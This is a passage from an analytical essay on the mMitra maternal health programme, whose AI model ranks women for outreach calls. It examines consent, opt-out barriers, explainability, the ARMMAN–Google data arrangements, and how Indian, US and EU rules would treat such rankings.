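Hospital workers reached more of the women on their lists than call-centre staff did. They had often met the women at enrolment, and they typically rang from home in the evening, after work. Call-centre staff worked fixed office hours and had longer lists. ARMMAN assigned women enrolled at a hospital to the workers there, so a woman's chance of a useful conversation depended partly on where she had signed up. It also depended on health workers taking on calls in addition to their existing jobs.

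Verma and colleagues give a more favourable account. They report that health workers had more interactive conversations because they knew the women on the list were likely to drop out. They quote one worker as saying, "we are targeting those who need this call the most". Ismail and colleagues quote the same worker's remarks about women forgetting that they had enrolled, but not those words.

Both papers report the same numbers of interviews, group discussions and hours of observation, so they almost certainly draw on the same fieldwork. The favourable account therefore isn't independent evidence, and the people who reported it had built the system. The accounts are compatible, since a worker can value a better list and still find the calls frustrating. But the workers' praise can't show that the list was better, because they didn't see how the women left off it would have responded.

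Ismail and colleagues also report that in 2022 Google was comparing two updated models with calling women in turn, and that the models' early advantage was smaller than in the 2021 study. The full comparison seems never to have been published, since the published trial from that year had no group called in turn. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have chosen more disadvantaged women, for whom a modest gain is worth more. That is possible, but a programme could use the same argument to excuse any model that fails to beat a simple rule, unless it decides beforehand how much extra weight to give a disadvantaged woman's listening.

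### What mothers could agree to or contest

Women give written consent when they enrol, and Verma and colleagues say the team makes sure they understand it, in a language the community chooses. The fieldwork suggests that this understanding often didn't last. Several women had forgotten enrolling or took the messages for spam. Hospital visits were stressful, and some women couldn't read the brochures, which also got lost. Agreeing to weekly health advice is also different from agreeing to let a model decide who gets extra help.

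Leaving the program was harder than joining it. A woman had to call a particular number and then wait for ARMMAN to call back and confirm. ARMMAN texted a reminder of this every month, but women who rarely used text messages could miss it. As a result, some women kept getting advice about a pregnancy they had lost. The service calls helped because a worker could stop the advice messages during the conversation.

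Mothers could have their details corrected during a service call, but those who missed the call couldn't ring back. During the pandemic, health workers used their own phones and some people harassed them, so ARMMAN now routes calls through a central number, at extra cost. One worker worried that a woman who missed a call from the hospital would be frightened and unable to find out what it was about. A line that accepted return calls could reassure these women and still protect staff.

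ARMMAN deliberately kept the model in the background so that taking part in mMitra would feel the same as before. The health workers' app showed a woman's name, age, stage of pregnancy and past call attempts, but not why the model had chosen her. A worker therefore couldn't have told a mother why her neighbour got a call and she didn't.

Ismail and colleagues didn't interview mothers about the model, because the mothers never dealt with it directly. That reasoning is weak, since the model affected every eligible woman by determining who got help. The researchers accompanied field staff on visits to three mothers, but those visits were for surveys about mMitra in general. Nobody has published what mothers think of being ranked, or which women they would put first.

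ARMMAN could easily have produced an explanation, because the 2022 system had only 40 possible priorities and looking up any woman's place would have taken seconds. Phoning every woman who missed out would take staff far more time. A recorded message could instead explain that staff can't call everyone, and that a woman who needs help can ask for a call.

Individual explanations also wouldn't reveal a pattern across thousands of women. In *Equity at the point of care*, Gao (2026) proposes that hospitals using software to rank patients in obstetric emergencies should review who lost priority, log every change to the rules and tell patients about the system. A programme like mMitra could do the same under less time pressure, for example by publishing each year the schooling levels of the women it called, passed over and excluded.

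### The non-profit's data and the company's model

ARMMAN controls the data. Verma and colleagues state that Google will never use the dataset commercially, and that the model sees no names or other details that directly identify a woman. These protections are useful, but the paper describing them was written mostly by Google's researchers. An outsider would have to see the agreement between ARMMAN and Google to know what happens if somebody breaks them.

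ARMMAN controlled the data but did not fully control the system. Google's staff built the model, tested it and ran it on Google's cloud, and review boards at both organisations approved the studies in which some women got no calls. ARMMAN's staff set the goals and could object to odd results, but they depended on Google to change the model. The ethnographic study also had funding from Google. This doesn't show that anybody acted badly, but most of the people who judged the system had a stake in it.

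Handing the model over gives ARMMAN more authority and more work. Its staff have to decide when to retrain the model, when to switch it off, and whether a new version treats women with little schooling worse.

### India

India's rules for AI are mostly guidance. The SAHELI team followed NITI Aayog's 2021 principles. In November 2025 the electronics and information technology ministry published the newer *India AI Governance Guidelines*, whose principles include fairness, accountability and putting people first. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute. They cover outreach rankings, but a mother couldn't use them to demand a call or an explanation.

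The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* call for ethical review, informed consent and human oversight. They are broad enough to cover a system like SAHELI, particularly when researchers test it on women in a trial. They are more specific to health than the ministry's principles, but they are also guidance.

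The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is binding, and it would cover ARMMAN's use of the ranking. The model may see no names, but ARMMAN matches its output to named women in order to phone them. Under the timetable that the government set in November 2025, most of the Act's duties start in May 2027. Several of them would affect mMitra:

- Withdrawing consent has to be about as easy as giving it. A signature at enrolment followed by a phone call and a call back to leave probably doesn't meet that standard.
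- An organisation that uses personal data to make a decision affecting someone has to ensure that the data are complete and accurate. Guessed incomes would be hard to defend.
- A woman can ask for a summary of her data and of what the organisation does with them.
- A mother under 18 counts as a child, so ARMMAN would need a parent's consent. The Act also restricts monitoring children's behaviour, which could include their listening records, and it is unclear whether the exemptions for health care would cover a phone service run by a charity.

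The Act exempts research unless the researcher uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Training a model on old records might qualify, but drawing up the weekly call list would not. The Act also gives no explicit right to an explanation of an automated decision. A woman might learn from the summary that ARMMAN ranks its members, but she couldn't insist on knowing why she ranked below the cut-off.

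### The United States

American health programmes that receive federal money must follow section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to algorithms through section 92.210 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024). The section bans discrimination through such tools and requires programmes to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

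Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concerned gender identity, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among them.

Whether HHS's nondiscrimination rule covers an outreach ranking depends on what the contact is for. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's summary, explains that a tool counts if staff use it to support clinical decisions, and that even a paper flowchart can qualify. The cost-prediction tool that Obermeyer and colleagues audited helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, so it would probably count. A model that only picks patients for appointment reminders probably wouldn't, since HHS's commentary on the rule excludes patient scheduling. For a ranking that selects patients for nurses' home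 visits, the answer would depend on how much care the visits involve.

The duty to look for risk applies only to tools with inputs that measure a protected characteristic. The cost tool didn't use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have had to examine it. If the supplier had removed those inputs, as the supplier of the English appointments model did with sex and ethnicity, the hospital would have had no such duty, although the tool could have been just as biased. The general ban would still apply, but a hospital is less likely to discover a breach if it doesn't have to look.

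Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 HHS also removed rules under which a policy could break that law through unequal effects, without intent to discriminate. Unequal statistics can still serve as evidence of intent. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change is limited to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its prohibited grounds of discrimination from older laws, including Title VI, so a hospital could argue that section 92.210, too, now prohibits only intentional racial discrimination.

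HHS also deleted a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. An American hospital that gave Black patients a fixed share of its calls, or applied maximin to racial groups, would now risk a complaint of intentional discrimination. Training the model to predict illness instead of cost would be much safer legally. In the audit, that change raised the Black share without using race.

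### The European Union

The EU AI Act doesn't cover mMitra, which operates in India, but it could cover a similar programme in Europe. The Act lists as high-risk the use of AI by public authorities, or organisations acting for them, to judge whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care. A health authority that used a model to decide who got a home-visiting service could well fall into this category. A clinic that used one to choose which patients to remind about appointments probably wouldn't, because patients would still have their appointments without a reminder. A charity that wasn't acting for a public authority would also be outside this category. The Act separately lists the triage of emergency patients, but this doesn't include routine outreach.

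A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles individuals. Using each woman's records to predict how she will behave is profiling, so a health authority couldn't avoid the rules by having a nurse approve the list.

If a ranking counts as high-risk, the organisation using it has to tell people that it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. Someone significantly affected by a decision who thinks it harms their health, safety or rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it. Missing a year of nurse visits could be significant enough, though missing a single phone call might not be. Patients can't ask about a decision they don't know was made, so the duty to inform them matters more here than the right to ask.

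These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A programme planning such a ranking should therefore prepare for them but not assume that patients can already rely on them.
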